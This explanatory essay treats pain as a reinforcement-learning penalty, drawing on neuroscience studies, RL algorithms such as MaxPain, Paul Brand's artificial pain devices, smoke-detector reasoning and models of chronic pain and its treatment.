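Pain begins when something damages or threatens an animal's body, and it makes the animal less likely to repeat whatever led to it. Pain evolved, so animals have no designer who can change it the way a developer can rewrite a language model's penalty if they dislike what the model has learned. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, argues that the core function of pain, which people usually think of as a sense like touch, is to steer behaviour away from harm, and that reinforcement learning explains how the brain does this.

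### Cues that predict pain

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a burn that counts as −10. A standard model of how an animal learns to fear the light, named after Rescorla and Wagner, is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the pain the light predicts, r is the pain that actually follows, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.4, V goes from 0 to −4 after the first burn, then to −6.4 and −7.84. The bracket is the *prediction error*, which shrinks as the burn becomes less of a surprise. If the light then comes on without a burn, the error is +7.84 and V recovers to −4.7.

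The brain responds to errors in predicting pain, both when pain comes unexpectedly and when expected pain does not come. *Pain, decisions, and actions* (Wiech and Tracey, 2013) reviews a brain-scanning study by Ploghaus and colleagues in which activity in the hippocampus and cerebellum rose in both cases.

One cue can also predict another. In a study by Seymour and colleagues, people saw two pictures in a row before a mild or a strong painful stimulus. The second picture always predicted the pain's strength correctly, and it sometimes reversed the expectation set by the first. When it did, activity in the anterior insula and the ventral striatum followed the change in expectation before any pain arrived. Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern because, like the Q-learning update, it corrects each estimate towards the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome.

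A person's own movements can become cues for pain too. Meulders and colleagues paired one joystick movement with a painful shock, but not another. Volunteers came to startle more strongly after the movement paired with the shock and took longer to begin it. This matters for people with back or joint pain, whose cues for pain mostly come from inside the body.

### Relief as a reward

An animal that has learned that a cue predicts pain can avoid the pain by acting before it starts. Once the pain has started, the animal can only escape it. If an animal expects a constant pain of −7 to continue and suddenly feels none, its prediction error is +7, the same as if it had expected nothing and received a reward of 7. Similarly, Seymour and colleagues found that when pictures predicted the end of a lasting pain, learning signals in the amygdala and midbrain resembled those for rewards. Signals in two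 frontal regions resembled those for punishments when the pictures predicted worse pain.

Lasting pain after an injury encourages rest, which helps healing. It also makes it harder to concentrate, which is a handicap if the animal could find a way to end the pain. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018) tested whether the brain reduces the pain while there is something to learn about relief.

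Researchers kept 19 people in constant pain with a heated device on the left arm, at about 44°C. Cooling the device by 13 degrees for four seconds gave brief relief. In three sessions, the participants saw one of two abstract images and pressed a left or right button. For one image, the better button brought relief 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. For the second image, the figures were 60 and 40 per cent. Three further sessions replayed the same images and outcomes, but the participants only pressed whichever button the screen showed, so they had no control over the relief.

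A simple model with a fixed learning rate, averaging 0.40, best described the choices. Sweating of the skin before each outcome fitted a different model somewhat better, although a stricter comparison was less conclusive. In that model, learning speeds up when recent outcomes have been surprising:

V ← V + κAδ

A ← (1 − η)A + η|δ|

Here V is the relief that an image predicts, δ is the prediction error, and A is the *associability*, a running average of the size of recent errors. The constants κ and η were both about 0.5. If A starts at 1 and V at 0, three reliefs in a row lower A to 0.5. If no relief comes on the next trial, A rises to 0.67.

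In the sessions with a choice, participants tended to rate their pain lower when A was high, but the correlation was weak (−0.18 on average) and only just statistically significant. In the sessions without a choice it averaged −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of session was not significant either. Control alone made no difference to pain ratings, which averaged 6.97 with a choice and 6.91 without. Without a choice, participants rated the pain as worse when they had more reason to expect relief and it didn't come, so expecting relief did not seem to soothe them as a placebo might.

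The scans linked A to activity in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, and prediction errors to the putamen, deeper inside. Both links reappeared in a second experiment, where the chances of relief drifted over time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one signal both sets the speed of learning and reduces the pain. They measured activity in the cingulate cortex without altering it, so something else may lower the pain when outcomes are uncertain. If they are right, the brain adjusts its own penalty while it learns, which a standard reinforcement learning agent does not do.

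### Why a successful response persists

A rat that hears a tone and jumps a barrier in time gets no shock. The jump has no visible result, so it is hard to see what rewards the rat for jumping.

Mowrer's two-process theory, which he developed with Lamoreaux among others, explains avoidance by a hidden reward. The animal first learns to fear the tone, as in the example of the light. It then learns to jump because jumping ends the tone and therefore the fear. If the tone predicts −8, escaping it gives a prediction error of +8, even though no shock was going to follow the jump.

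The theory that fear drives avoidance has difficulty explaining well-trained animals, which often show little fear but keep jumping. Because the tone keeps ending without a shock, their fear should fade and they should jump less, yet some continue for hundreds of trials. In the 1950s, Sidman found that rats would press a lever to postpone shocks that came without a warning signal. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time could act as the signal. In 1966, Herrnstein and Hineline therefore made the shocks random, so that pressing the lever only made them less frequent on average. Most of their rats still learned to press it.

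Some evidence does favour Mowrer. According to Wiech and Tracey, fear-related activity in the amygdala and insula seems to continue in people who avoid a bad outcome. But activity there isn't the same as fear, and most studies of this kind use the threat of losing money instead of the threat of pain.

A reinforcement learning agent can keep avoiding a shock without any fear to reduce. It learns from early shocks that staying is worth −8 and jumping is worth 0, so it jumps. Like the robot hand that never touched the block, it then gets the return it expected and has no prediction error to correct, so it can keep jumping after the shocks have stopped. The brain, however, may treat safety as a kind of reward. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the medial orbitofrontal cortex became more active both when people won money and when they avoided losing it.

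### Learning reward and punishment separately

Robots usually have one controller that treats punishments as negative rewards. It is unclear whether brains do the same. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) cites neuroscience research that points to distinct but interacting pathways. Yet some regions handle both reward and punishment. When people chose between options that could bring money or a painful stimulus, activity in the striatum rose with reward errors and fell with pain errors, as it would if the region used a single scale. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) adds that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, another supposed reward region, takes part in pain learning. However, a scan averages over many nerve cells, so separate groups of cells for reward and pain could lie side by side in the same region.

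Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, ask whether separation would be useful even for a machine. As on the classroom grid, Q-learning can leave a square beside a pit looking no worse than any other. Their algorithm, *MaxPain*, uses the ordinary Q-learning update for a table of rewards, Q⁺, and learns a second table for punishments, Q⁻, which assumes the worst next action:

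Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α [ r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

Here r⁻ is the penalty the agent receives, or zero if it receives a reward. The table of rewards likewise counts penalties as zero. The agent chooses its actions by weighing the values in both tables.

Suppose a goal is worth 10, a pit is worth −10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The short route to the goal takes five steps, and its first step leads to a square beside the pit. The long route takes seven steps, and its first step leads to a square three steps from the pit.

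| First step | Best case, Q⁺ | Worst case, Q⁻ | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.56 | −9.00 | −1.22 |
| Long route | 5.31 | −7.29 | −0.99 |

An agent that uses only the first column takes the short route, and falls in if it slips or tries a random action at the wrong moment. An agent with equal weights takes the long route, but switches to the short one if the reward table has more than about 58 per cent of the weight. The designer therefore still has to choose how cautious the agent should be.

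Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of the mountain car problem, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They report substantially better early exploration and learning, and much safer behaviour. The benefit comes early because falling into a pit also raises the values in the punishment table for the squares around it, so the agent learns where the danger is after fewer falls.

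Wang and Uchibe argue that MaxPain and its successors still learn the two parts too independently. In their version, the preferences of the pain-avoiding policy feed into the reward-seeking one:

π⁺(a | s) ∝ π_avoid(a | s) × e^(ηQ⁺(s, a))

Here η sets how strongly the expected reward counts. Suppose the expected reward alone would favour a risky action over a safe one by 3 to 1, and the pain-avoiding policy gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent then chooses the risky action with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent, instead of the 75 per cent it would have from reward alone. They report that this approach improved safety and made learning more stable in grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, while the robots did about as well at their task. These methods learn from collisions and don't guarantee a limit on them.

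Caution also reduces the reward an agent collects. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency when an agent combines several value functions. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* describes simulations in which a built-in fearful tendency to withdraw made learning safer, but agents gained rewards more slowly. Strengthening that tendency only when the agent was uncertain gave a better balance.

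### When pain is missing or does not matter

Leprosy destroys the nerves that carry pain. The surgeon Paul Brand, who worked with leprosy patients in India and later in Louisiana, argued that they lost fingers and toes through injury and infection, not because the disease itself made the flesh decay. *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (Yancey, 2003) reprints a 1978 interview in which Brand describes patients who had lost all their toes because they wore tight shoes. Pain would have made other people loosen the shoes or change how they walked, but these patients felt none, so they received no penalty for each step.

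Some people are born unable to feel pain. Brand's 1993 book on pain opens with the early death of such a child (summarised in McEntyre 1997). Milder cases suggest that even a little pain helps. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the Marsili family, who feel pain only briefly because of a mutation. They have broken bones and scars but escape the worst injuries. The essay also mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, who regularly burns and cuts herself doing housework. She is also unusually forgetful, so her lack of pain may not be the only cause of these injuries.

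In *pain asymbolia*, people feel pain but have no urge to stop it. Wiech and Tracey report that people with the condition commonly have severe injuries, partly because they do nothing to protect a wound. Morphine can produce a temporary version. Some patients who receive it after the pain has begun say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. A German patient showed the reverse after a stroke left him unable to feel heat normally on one side of his body. When researchers applied enough heat to his arm, he found it clearly unpleasant but refused to call it even slight pain.

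People with asymbolia can feel pain without being motivated to avoid it. In reinforcement learning terms, they still get the observation, but the penalty attached to it is close to zero. This missing motive may explain their injuries, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because the brain damage that causes asymbolia may also affect judgement.

### Paul Brand's artificial pain

Brand and a team of engineers tried to build a replacement for the missing pain signal. In the interview with Yancey, he describes a glove that gave an electric shock when the wearer pressed too hard. He had watched a patient get a shock for turning a screwdriver too forcefully, then switch the device off to finish the job, at the risk of injury. Brand concluded that a cut-off switch was "self-defeating", and that a useful system would have to omit it or put it out of the patient's reach.

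Branwen summarises a longer account from Brand's book, in which patients wore gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and gave warnings. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping what they were doing was inconvenient. When the team added shocks, patients turned them off before doing something dangerous and turned them on again afterwards.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen even to a patient who understands the danger. Suppose finishing the job is worth 5 and pressing too hard will cause an injury worth −20 in 30 days. If the patient discounts the future by 5 per cent a day, the injury counts for only 20 × 0.95³⁰, or 4.3, which is less than the value of finishing the job.

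| Device | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|
| Warning only | 5 − 4.3 = 0.7 |
| Shock worth −10, no switch | 5 − 4.3 − 10 = −9.3 |
| Shock with a switch that takes 0.2 of effort to use | 5 − 4.3 − 0.2 = 0.5 |

The patient learns nothing new from the warning, so it doesn't change their behaviour. The shock works only if the patient can't remove it. A patient who switches it off is doing what a robot does when it exploits a loophole in its sensors, stopping the penalty while the damage continues.

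According to Branwen, Brand's book describes the patients' behaviour as the ultimate cause of the project's failure. But in 1978 Brand said that his team had abandoned the attempt partly because the metal and electronic parts broke down after a few hundred uses, while a pain cell has to work millions of times. He also described only one patient using the switch, and did not say how many others did the same.

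Brand's patients also received help that didn't depend on a warning signal they could ignore. In an article adapted from the book, he recalls a retired surgeon who made shoes for them and kept adjusting each pair until the foot showed no more stress points.

### Must pain be hard to override?

Pain keeps interrupting people even when they know its cause and can do nothing about it, whereas they can dismiss a warning light once they have considered it. Branwen's explanation is a hypothesis from an essay, not an experimental result. He suggests that a brain plans with estimates that can be badly wrong, and that survival and reproduction, the ultimate test, come far too rarely to correct them. Pain provides constant feedback on the state of the body. Because it counts as a penalty in every decision, whether the person wants it to or not, a bad plan becomes steadily less attractive.

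On this view, people can't set the penalty from pain to zero, but a large enough expected reward can outweigh it. People accept injections, for example, and a trapped climber may saw off a hand to survive.

By contrast, Morsella in 2005 imagined a nervous system without this inner conflict, in which running across hot sand would feel good if it were the best way to reach water. Branwen replies that the plan might be wrong, since the sand could be hotter than expected or there might be no water.

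Under the update rule for the warning light, if a feeling only expresses what the plan already predicts, r always equals V, the prediction error is zero, and the mistake is never corrected. So r has to come from something independent of the plan and carry enough weight, but this doesn't show that the signal has to hurt. A mind could in principle monitor its skin temperature and be unable to ignore the reading, yet not suffer. Branwen rules this out by defining the painfulness of pain as the unavoidable urge. A reader who thinks that an urge and a feeling are different things has no reason to accept that definition.

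Whether an animal or person would benefit from being able to switch off pain depends on how often they would do so by mistake. Suppose each correct use gains 1 and each mistake loses 20. With ten mistakes in 100 uses, the gains total 90 and the losses 200, so they would be better off without the ability. The ability is beneficial only if fewer than one use in 21 is a mistake. Branwen likewise accepts that a being that could plan its movements flawlessly would not need painful pain.

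People can't switch pain off, and it can become chronic, which National Geographic defines as lasting more than three months. In many patients, pain that began with an injury persists long after the injury has healed. It then penalises harmless movements, even when the person knows they are harmless. Brand thought that fewer than 1 per cent of pains were out of control in this way, but he gave no data, and he admitted that working with people who lacked pain might have skewed his view. Natural selection acts only weakly against suffering that barely affects survival or the number of offspring, so a pain system that evolution has favoured can still be terrible to live with.

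Chronic pain is also a problem for the idea that pain shows the true state of the body. The brain changes the signal in other ways. Wiech and Tracey point out that a new runner's joint pain might be negligible if the same person were running from an attacker. If Zhang and colleagues are right, uncertainty about relief lowers pain too. The brain evidently has ways to reduce pain, but a person can't use most of them at will. This fits a narrower version of Branwen's idea, in which deliberate planning must not be able to change pain but the rest of the brain can.

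The medical cases don't show whether people need pain to avoid injury or only information about harm. People with leprosy or congenital insensitivity to pain lack both the information and the motive to protect themselves, so their injuries would be just as likely if painless information were enough. Brand's device gave his patients the information, and as far as anyone reports their judgement was sound, so it is the most relevant evidence. A fair test would give some patients a warning light, others a shock they could switch off and others a shock they couldn't, and count the injuries in each group. No such comparison appears in Brand's interview or Branwen's summary of the book.

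## Why brains tolerate excessive avoidance, and how it is corrected

Someone who hurt their back a month ago and has run out of groceries can't be sure the back has healed, so either carrying the bags or staying at home could be the wrong choice. Resting a healthy back wastes a day, while straining an injured one may add months to the recovery. When one mistake does so much more harm than the other, the best policy makes the less harmful one often.

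### The cost of false alarms

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this argument to explain why anxiety, pain, coughing and vomiting so often seem excessive. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because one that stayed silent during a fire would be far worse. If a response gives complete protection, it is worth making whenever

p > C_R / C_D

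where p is the probability of danger, C_R is the cost of responding and C_D is the cost of not responding when the danger is real. In Nesse's example, running from a noise costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000. An animal should therefore run if there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that a lion made the noise. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. Strictly, that is true only of noises right at the threshold. An animal also runs from noises that are more likely to be lions, so its overall share of false alarms is lower.

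Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, give the person with the bad back a similar choice. In their simulation, the outcomes have these values:

| | Injured | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |

If the probability of injury is b, the expected values are

acting: 100 − 500b

resting: 200b − 100

Resting is better once b is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. At 30 per cent, acting is worth −50 points and resting −40, so the person should rest, although 70 of every 100 such rests will be unnecessary. The threshold depends only on how many points each mistake loses compared with the right choice. Resting when healthy is 200 points worse than acting, and acting when injured is 500 points worse than resting, so the threshold is 200/(200 + 500), or 2/7.

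A system with many false alarms can be the best one available, but a particular person's avoidance may still not be sensible. That depends on how bad each outcome really is, which is hard to measure. Mahajan and colleagues admit that they chose their values rather arbitrarily. If acting on an injured back scored −100 instead of −400, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

Nesse concludes that doctors can often suppress defences safely, because defences are often stronger than the situation requires, but that occasionally the defence is needed. For example, suppressing a patient's cough too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia. He also notes that better information reduces false alarms without adding to the danger. A person with a bad back can get such information by carefully bending over.

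### Acting, resting or testing the back

Mahajan and colleagues add this option in a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model in which the agent has to infer the true state from unreliable clues. The true state is either healthy or injured, and it stays the same throughout an episode. The agent's belief, b, is its estimated probability of being injured. Acting or resting ends the episode. Before that, the agent can gather clues by waiting or by *probing* the injury, which incurs a 4-point penalty if the injury is real and none if it has healed.

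Each probe or wait produces a reading on a scale up to 100. When the agent probes, the average reading differs by 15 between an injured body and a healthy one, and single readings vary with a standard deviation of 15. When it waits, the averages differ by only 5 and the standard deviation is 30. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b/(1 − b) ← b/(1 − b) × P(reading | injured) / P(reading | healthy)

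An average reading from a healthy body multiplies these odds by 0.61 after a probe, but by 0.986 after a wait. The table shows a healed agent's belief if it starts at 50 per cent and every reading is average.

| Number of readings | Belief after probing | Belief after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 8% | 48% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 20% |

The model explains why people prod an injury even though it hurts. When the injury is equally likely to have healed or not, resting straight away is worth 0 and acting is worth −150. Probing once and then making the better choice is worth about 14, with an expected penalty of 2 for the probe. An agent that can probe several times does even better. But if probing gave readings as poor as those from waiting, a single probe would almost never change the decision, so the pain would serve no purpose. This would happen with a stiff back that hurts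 equally whether or not it has healed.

Mahajan and colleagues then simulated an agent whose injury had healed. Its initial belief in the injury was halfway between the level at which it would act and the level at which it would rest. When the penalty for probing the injury was 4 points, the agent probed, its belief fell towards zero, and it could go back to normal activity. When they raised the penalty to 16, the agent preferred to wait. Its belief then changed little, and it chose to rest more often. They call this *information restriction*. In their model, lasting pain is proportional to the belief in an injury, so the pain continues for as long as the agent wrongly believes it is injured.

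The agent stops probing because it expects pain, even though the injury has healed. When it assigns a 50 per cent probability to still being injured, the expected penalty for a probe is 8 points, but the actual penalty would be zero. This resembles the hot-stove effect, except that the agent takes into account how informative a probe would be and still does not probe.

The result seems to depend on the penalty for waiting, which the paper gives as 0.5 in one place and zero in another. Averaging 36 readings from waiting gives as much information as one probe. At 0.5 each, those waits add 18 points, which is more than a probe adds even if the injury is real. If waiting carries no penalty, an agent with unlimited time would never probe, however small the penalty for probing. The agent prefers waiting when the penalty for probing is higher but not when it is lower, which seems to require a waiting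 penalty between zero and 0.5, or to depend on the limit of 100 steps per episode.

A wrong starting belief can also cause problems. A healed agent that starts out nearly convinced it is injured takes longer to drop that belief, while an injured agent that starts out nearly convinced it is healthy makes a greater number of painful probes before it rests.

All of these results come from simulation. Mahajan and colleagues have not fitted the model to anyone's behaviour or brain activity, though they suggest people with a torn knee ligament as a good test. The simulated injury also never heals or gets worse during an episode, so the agent can test it without risking further damage. They suggest that the model might explain a puzzling finding about sciatica, in which patients who start with muscle weakness tend to recover better. Their explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that returning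 strength is a clearer sign of healing than fading pain.

### Squid and sea bass

There is better evidence that heightened sensitivity after an injury can save an animal's life. In 2014 Crook, Walters and colleagues published an experiment with squid and one of their natural predators, the black sea bass. They cut off the tip of one arm, which makes a squid more sensitive to threats and to touch anywhere on its body. In some squid, they first injected the arm with magnesium chloride, which blocked all nerve activity there during the injury and so prevented the later sensitivity. Six hours after the injury, when the drug had long worn off, they put each squid in a large tank with the fish for 30 minutes.

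*Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (2018) gives the results:

| Squid | Killed within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Injured, no sensitivity | 81% |
| Injured, with sensitivity | 55% |
| Uninjured, with the injection | 25% |
| Uninjured, without the injection | 20% |

The fish singled out injured squid, although people watching could see no difference in how the squid looked or behaved. The sensitivity cut deaths among injured squid by 26 percentage points, but they still died more than twice as often as uninjured ones. Science News' *Pain may keep predators away, in squid anyway* reports that injured squid began defending themselves while the bass were farther away. The injection did not affect camouflage, escape or the fish's interest in the squid, so the drug itself probably doesn't explain the difference.

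Similar results exist for small crustaceans called amphipods. After an electric shock, they spent more time sheltering, and goldfish caught fewer of them. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025) adds that mice with chronic pain became more averse to the smell of a predator's urine, and that fruit flies with nerve damage fled from heat at a lower temperature. The mouse and fly results show greater caution, but they don't show that it helped the animals survive.

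The squid experiment is evidence that a few hours of extra sensitivity helps an animal that a predator is hunting. Half an hour in a tank can't show how much feeding and mating a squid would lose if it stayed that sensitive for weeks. The experiment is also weak evidence about chronic pain in people, who are seldom at risk from predators and whose pain can last for years.

### Losses in people with chronic pain

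If an injury makes animals more careful about threats in general, people in lasting pain might react more strongly to losses that have nothing to do with their bodies. Mancini, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Enhanced behavioural and neural sensitivity to punishments in chronic pain and fatigue* (2024), with 29 people who had chronic inflammatory arthritis and 28 healthy people. Each participant chose between four boxes 240 times while in a brain scanner. Every box had a chance of winning £1 and a separate chance of losing £1, and both drifted over time.

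The researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model to the choices, with a *punishment sensitivity* that multiplies the effect of each loss. This averaged 9.95 in the patients and 5.78 in the healthy group, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 1.39 to 8.02. With each group's average settings, a first loss lowers the estimated value of a box by about 5.4 for a patient and 3.3 for a healthy person. Sensitivity to rewards was also higher in the patients, but the interval for that difference included zero. The scans showed that brain regions including the posterior insula responded more strongly to unexpected losses in the patients.

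The patients nevertheless won about as much money as the healthy participants. They also forgot faster and made more random choices, which the researchers attributed to the general effect of pain and fatigue on attention. Sex might account for some of the differences, since 27 of the 29 patients were women, compared with 18 of the 28 healthy participants.

Mancini and colleagues call the study exploratory. It measured everyone at one point in time, so it can't show whether chronic pain raises sensitivity to losses or whether people with high sensitivity are more likely to develop chronic pain. The findings may also not apply to other painful conditions. The researchers cite work that found weaker brain responses to both rewards and punishments in people with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain.

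### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

A false alarm does more harm when the animal doesn't soon find out that it was false, and successful avoidance keeps the animal from finding out. Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded, to avoid the shock that would follow. *Avoidance learning* (2015) recounts that the dogs kept jumping when the buzzer sounded long after the researchers had switched the shock off for good.

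The Rescorla–Wagner model of fear learning can explain part of this. In its full form, the prediction error depends on everything present at the time:

error = r − (V₁ + V₂ + …)

If the buzzer predicts −8 and the dog has learned that jumping is worth +8, then when the dog jumps and nothing happens, the error is 0 − (−8 + 8) = 0. The buzzer therefore keeps its value of −8 however often this is repeated. If the dog couldn't jump and still nothing happened, the error would be +8 and the dog's fear of the buzzer would begin to fade.

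People take similar precautions, which Lovibond and other psychologists study as *safety behaviours*. Someone who always wears a back brace to lift boxes and is never hurt can credit the brace each time and keep believing that lifting is dangerous.

Mowrer's theory, in which fear drives avoidance, can't easily explain Solomon's dogs either. They still jumped after a treatment that repeated the buzzer without a shock, which normally reduces fear. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) trained people to avoid something unpleasant with little effort, and found that the avoidance persisted after they extinguished the fear.

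Nesse's rule suggests why avoidance persists when its penalty is small. Even an ideal learner would need a lot of evidence to give it up. If a jump carries a penalty of 0.1 and a shock a penalty of 8, jumping is worthwhile as long as the chance of a shock is above 1 in 80. A dog that starts with no idea of this chance and learns by Bayes' rule would have to stay put through 78 buzzers without a shock before its estimate fell to 1 in 80. A dog that remembers being shocked would need more. Nobody has shown that dogs make such a calculation.

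Avoidance may also persist out of habit. Wiech and Tracey distinguish avoidance that serves a goal from avoidance that has become automatic. Someone who avoids bending because they expect an injury may start again once they no longer expect one, but someone who avoids it out of habit may keep doing so even after the pain that started it has been successfully treated.

Some animals also seem predisposed to give up avoidance slowly. Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain prone to anxious behaviour, avoid shocks almost perfectly and so can't notice when the shocks stop. According to *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* (2019), they also persist for another reason, because even when they had reduced their avoidance by the end of one session, they avoided again on the first trial of the next. Housing the rats in pairs,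 which reduces anxiety, helped them avoid less within a session but did not stop avoidance from returning at the start of the next.

### The fear-avoidance account of chronic pain

The *fear-avoidance model* applies these ideas to people whose pain continues after an injury should have healed. Lethem and colleagues first proposed it to explain why some patients with back pain seem to feel more pain than their condition suggests. *Are We Any Closer to Understanding How Chronic Pain Develops?* (Delgado-Sanchez, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the two courses the model predicts. People with little fear keep moving, find out how much the injury really limits them, and recover. People with a lot of fear avoid movement, which makes them more afraid and physically weaker.

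Later versions added *catastrophising*, the tendency to interpret pain as a sign of serious harm, and heightened attention to sensations in the body. *Endurance and avoidance response patterns in pain patients* (2021) explains that avoiding a movement reduces pain and distress at first, which rewards the avoidance, but in the long run people lose fitness, company and enjoyable activities. The fear can also spread. Someone who hurt their back lifting a box may begin to avoid lifting a child, and then bending of any kind. *Generalization of fear of movement-related pain and avoidance behavior* (2022) notes that such generalising is normally useful, because an animal doesn't have to learn about each new danger separately.

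The model has predicted disability well. Delgado-Sanchez and colleagues graded the evidence for it as B on a scale from A to D, meaning that studies that follow groups over time or compare patients with others gave consistent results. They also found that the model is almost entirely psychological and doesn't explain why some people are more fearful in the first place. Results for some of its parts, such as sensitivity to anxiety, have been mixed.

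Other critics question whether fear causes the disability. *The relationship between psychosocial factors and reported disability* (2022) objects that most studies test whether fear predicts disability, not whether pain leads to disability *through* fear. A bad injury could make people both frightened and disabled, so fear could predict disability without causing it. The paper cites a study of people with fibromyalgia that found no relationship between fear and the other factors it measured, and suggests confidence in one's ability to cope as a possible alternative. *Physical activity and the mediating effect of fear, depression, anxiety, and catastrophizing* (2017) also finds gaps in the evidence for the steps from pain to disability, even though researchers already use the model to design treatments.

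Mahajan and colleagues offer their model as a complement to the fear-avoidance account, which explains lasting pain mainly by loss of fitness. Their model explains it by a belief that never gets corrected. If loss of fitness is the main cause, exercise should help even patients who still believe their back is injured. If the belief is the main cause, convincing evidence of healing should reduce the pain before the muscles recover.

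### Unlearning avoidance

Psychologists call the loss of a learned response *extinction*, and they usually produce it by presenting the warning signal repeatedly without the harm. Treatment for avoidance also requires that the patient not avoid what they fear. In *exposure* therapy, a person who is afraid to bend does it without the brace or other precautions, and finds out what happens.

Experiments with rats use a more forceful version. The rats first learn to step onto a platform when a tone warns of a shock. Researchers later play the tone without shocks while the rats cannot reach the platform. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* (2015), rats repeated this daily until the tone hardly interrupted their other activity. This took up to three sessions for 45 per cent of the rats, four for 23 per cent and five for 32 per cent.

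Rats with a longer history of avoidance may be harder to treat. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020) compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. When a barrier blocked the platform, both groups froze equally at first. After four days of tones without shocks, the group with more training froze significantly more. However, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) found in three experiments that rats with a history of avoidance lost their fear about as well as a comparison group. The findings are compatible if the harm in the 2020 study came from the longer training with tones and shocks rather than from the avoidance itself.

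Exposure is less straightforward for chronic pain than for a fear of shocks. Researchers can switch off a shock, but a patient with back pain may well still hurt when bending. The therapy then can't teach the patient that bending is painless, only that the pain doesn't mean damage. If bending would hurt just as much with an injured back, the patient can't tell from the pain whether there is damage. They need some other sign, such as still being able to lift the same weight the next day.

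Graded activity, by contrast, keeps the pain low. Cordier and Diers (2018), in *Learning and Unlearning of Pain*, point out that patients who walk until it hurts and then rest learn that stopping brings relief. They recommend an 80 per cent rule, under which a patient who can climb 50 stairs in a minute climbs only 40 in that time, and so stops before the pain starts. In terms of the injury model, this lowers the penalty for probing, because the patient learns what the body can do without much pain. The patient still has to measure the limit again from time to time, or the rule will keep them at 40 stairs after they have recovered.

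*Operant* treatment applies the same principle to everything that might reward pain behaviour. Patients take painkillers at fixed times instead of when the pain is bad, so pain no longer leads to relief from a pill. They plan enjoyable activities for each week. A partner learns to encourage healthy activity and respond less to moaning or limping, because studies of patients with chronic pain found more pain when a caring partner was present. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients also work on frightening thoughts about pain and learn ways to cope with it.

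Cordier and Diers report success with operant treatment in people with fibromyalgia and chronic back pain, and call cognitive behavioural therapy very effective. They give no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much a typical patient improves or how long the improvement lasts. The treatments also combine several elements, so it is hard to attribute the result to extinction. A patient might improve because they lost their fear, got fitter, took their medicine more regularly or received more attention from a therapist.

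The laboratory evidence doesn't settle this either. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019) notes that in most experiments on human fear, participants can't avoid the unpleasant event. Researchers instead measure sweating or ask participants how afraid they are. But a treatment can reduce fear without stopping avoidance, as it did in the dogs and in Vervliet and Indekeu's participants.

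### Why relapse is common

A patient's fear often returns after extinction. Cordier and Diers explain that extinction adds a new memory, which suppresses the old one without erasing it. Fear spreads easily from one situation to others, but the new memory tends to stay tied to the place and circumstances of the treatment.

For example, the old memory might give bending a value of −8, and successful treatment might add a memory of safety worth +7. In the clinic, the patient expects only −1 and bends without much trouble. If the patient recalls the safety memory only half as strongly at home, the expected value is −8 + 3.5 = −4.5, and the patient may start to avoid bending again.

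A change of surroundings can cause a relapse, which is known as *renewal*. Fear can also return with time alone, as the newer memory fades. In *reinstatement*, a stressful event or a new bout of pain revives the old fear. This is a particular problem in chronic pain because further bouts are likely even after successful treatment, whereas someone who has lost a fear of dogs may never be bitten again.

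Cordier and Diers therefore recommend many sessions within a short time, in different places and under both high and low stress. In the example above, practising at home and at work would help the patient recall more of the safety memory in those places. The old memory would still exist, so a recovered patient may need a few more sessions after a setback.

### Learning and natural selection

Treatment and experience change what a person believes about danger. Natural selection changes the inherited tendency to respond at a given level of danger, and only through differences in survival and reproduction. A squid caught by a sea bass doesn't learn from it, but if squid differ in how sensitive they become after an injury, and their offspring inherit the difference, the sensitivity that helps squid survive will become more common.

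Selection favours whatever does best on average, which can be very hard on individuals. If 1,000 animals each have a 30 per cent chance of being injured, and the values in the model apply, resting scores 10 points more per animal than acting, so selection would favour resting even though about 700 of them would rest for nothing. The smoke-detector argument explains these false alarms, but not why an animal would still believe it is injured long after it has healed, which is a failure of learning within its own lifetime.

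Inherited caution can also be out of date. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* (2014) describes human defences as a product of past environments, good enough to keep people alive but never perfectly designed. Suppose injury was once as dangerous as it is in the model, and medical care has since reduced the penalty for acting on an injured back from 400 points to 100. The best threshold for resting is now a 50 per cent chance of injury, but a person who has inherited the old threshold still rests at 29 per cent. If their chance of injury is 40 per cent, they rest, with an expected value of −20, when acting would have an expected value of +20.

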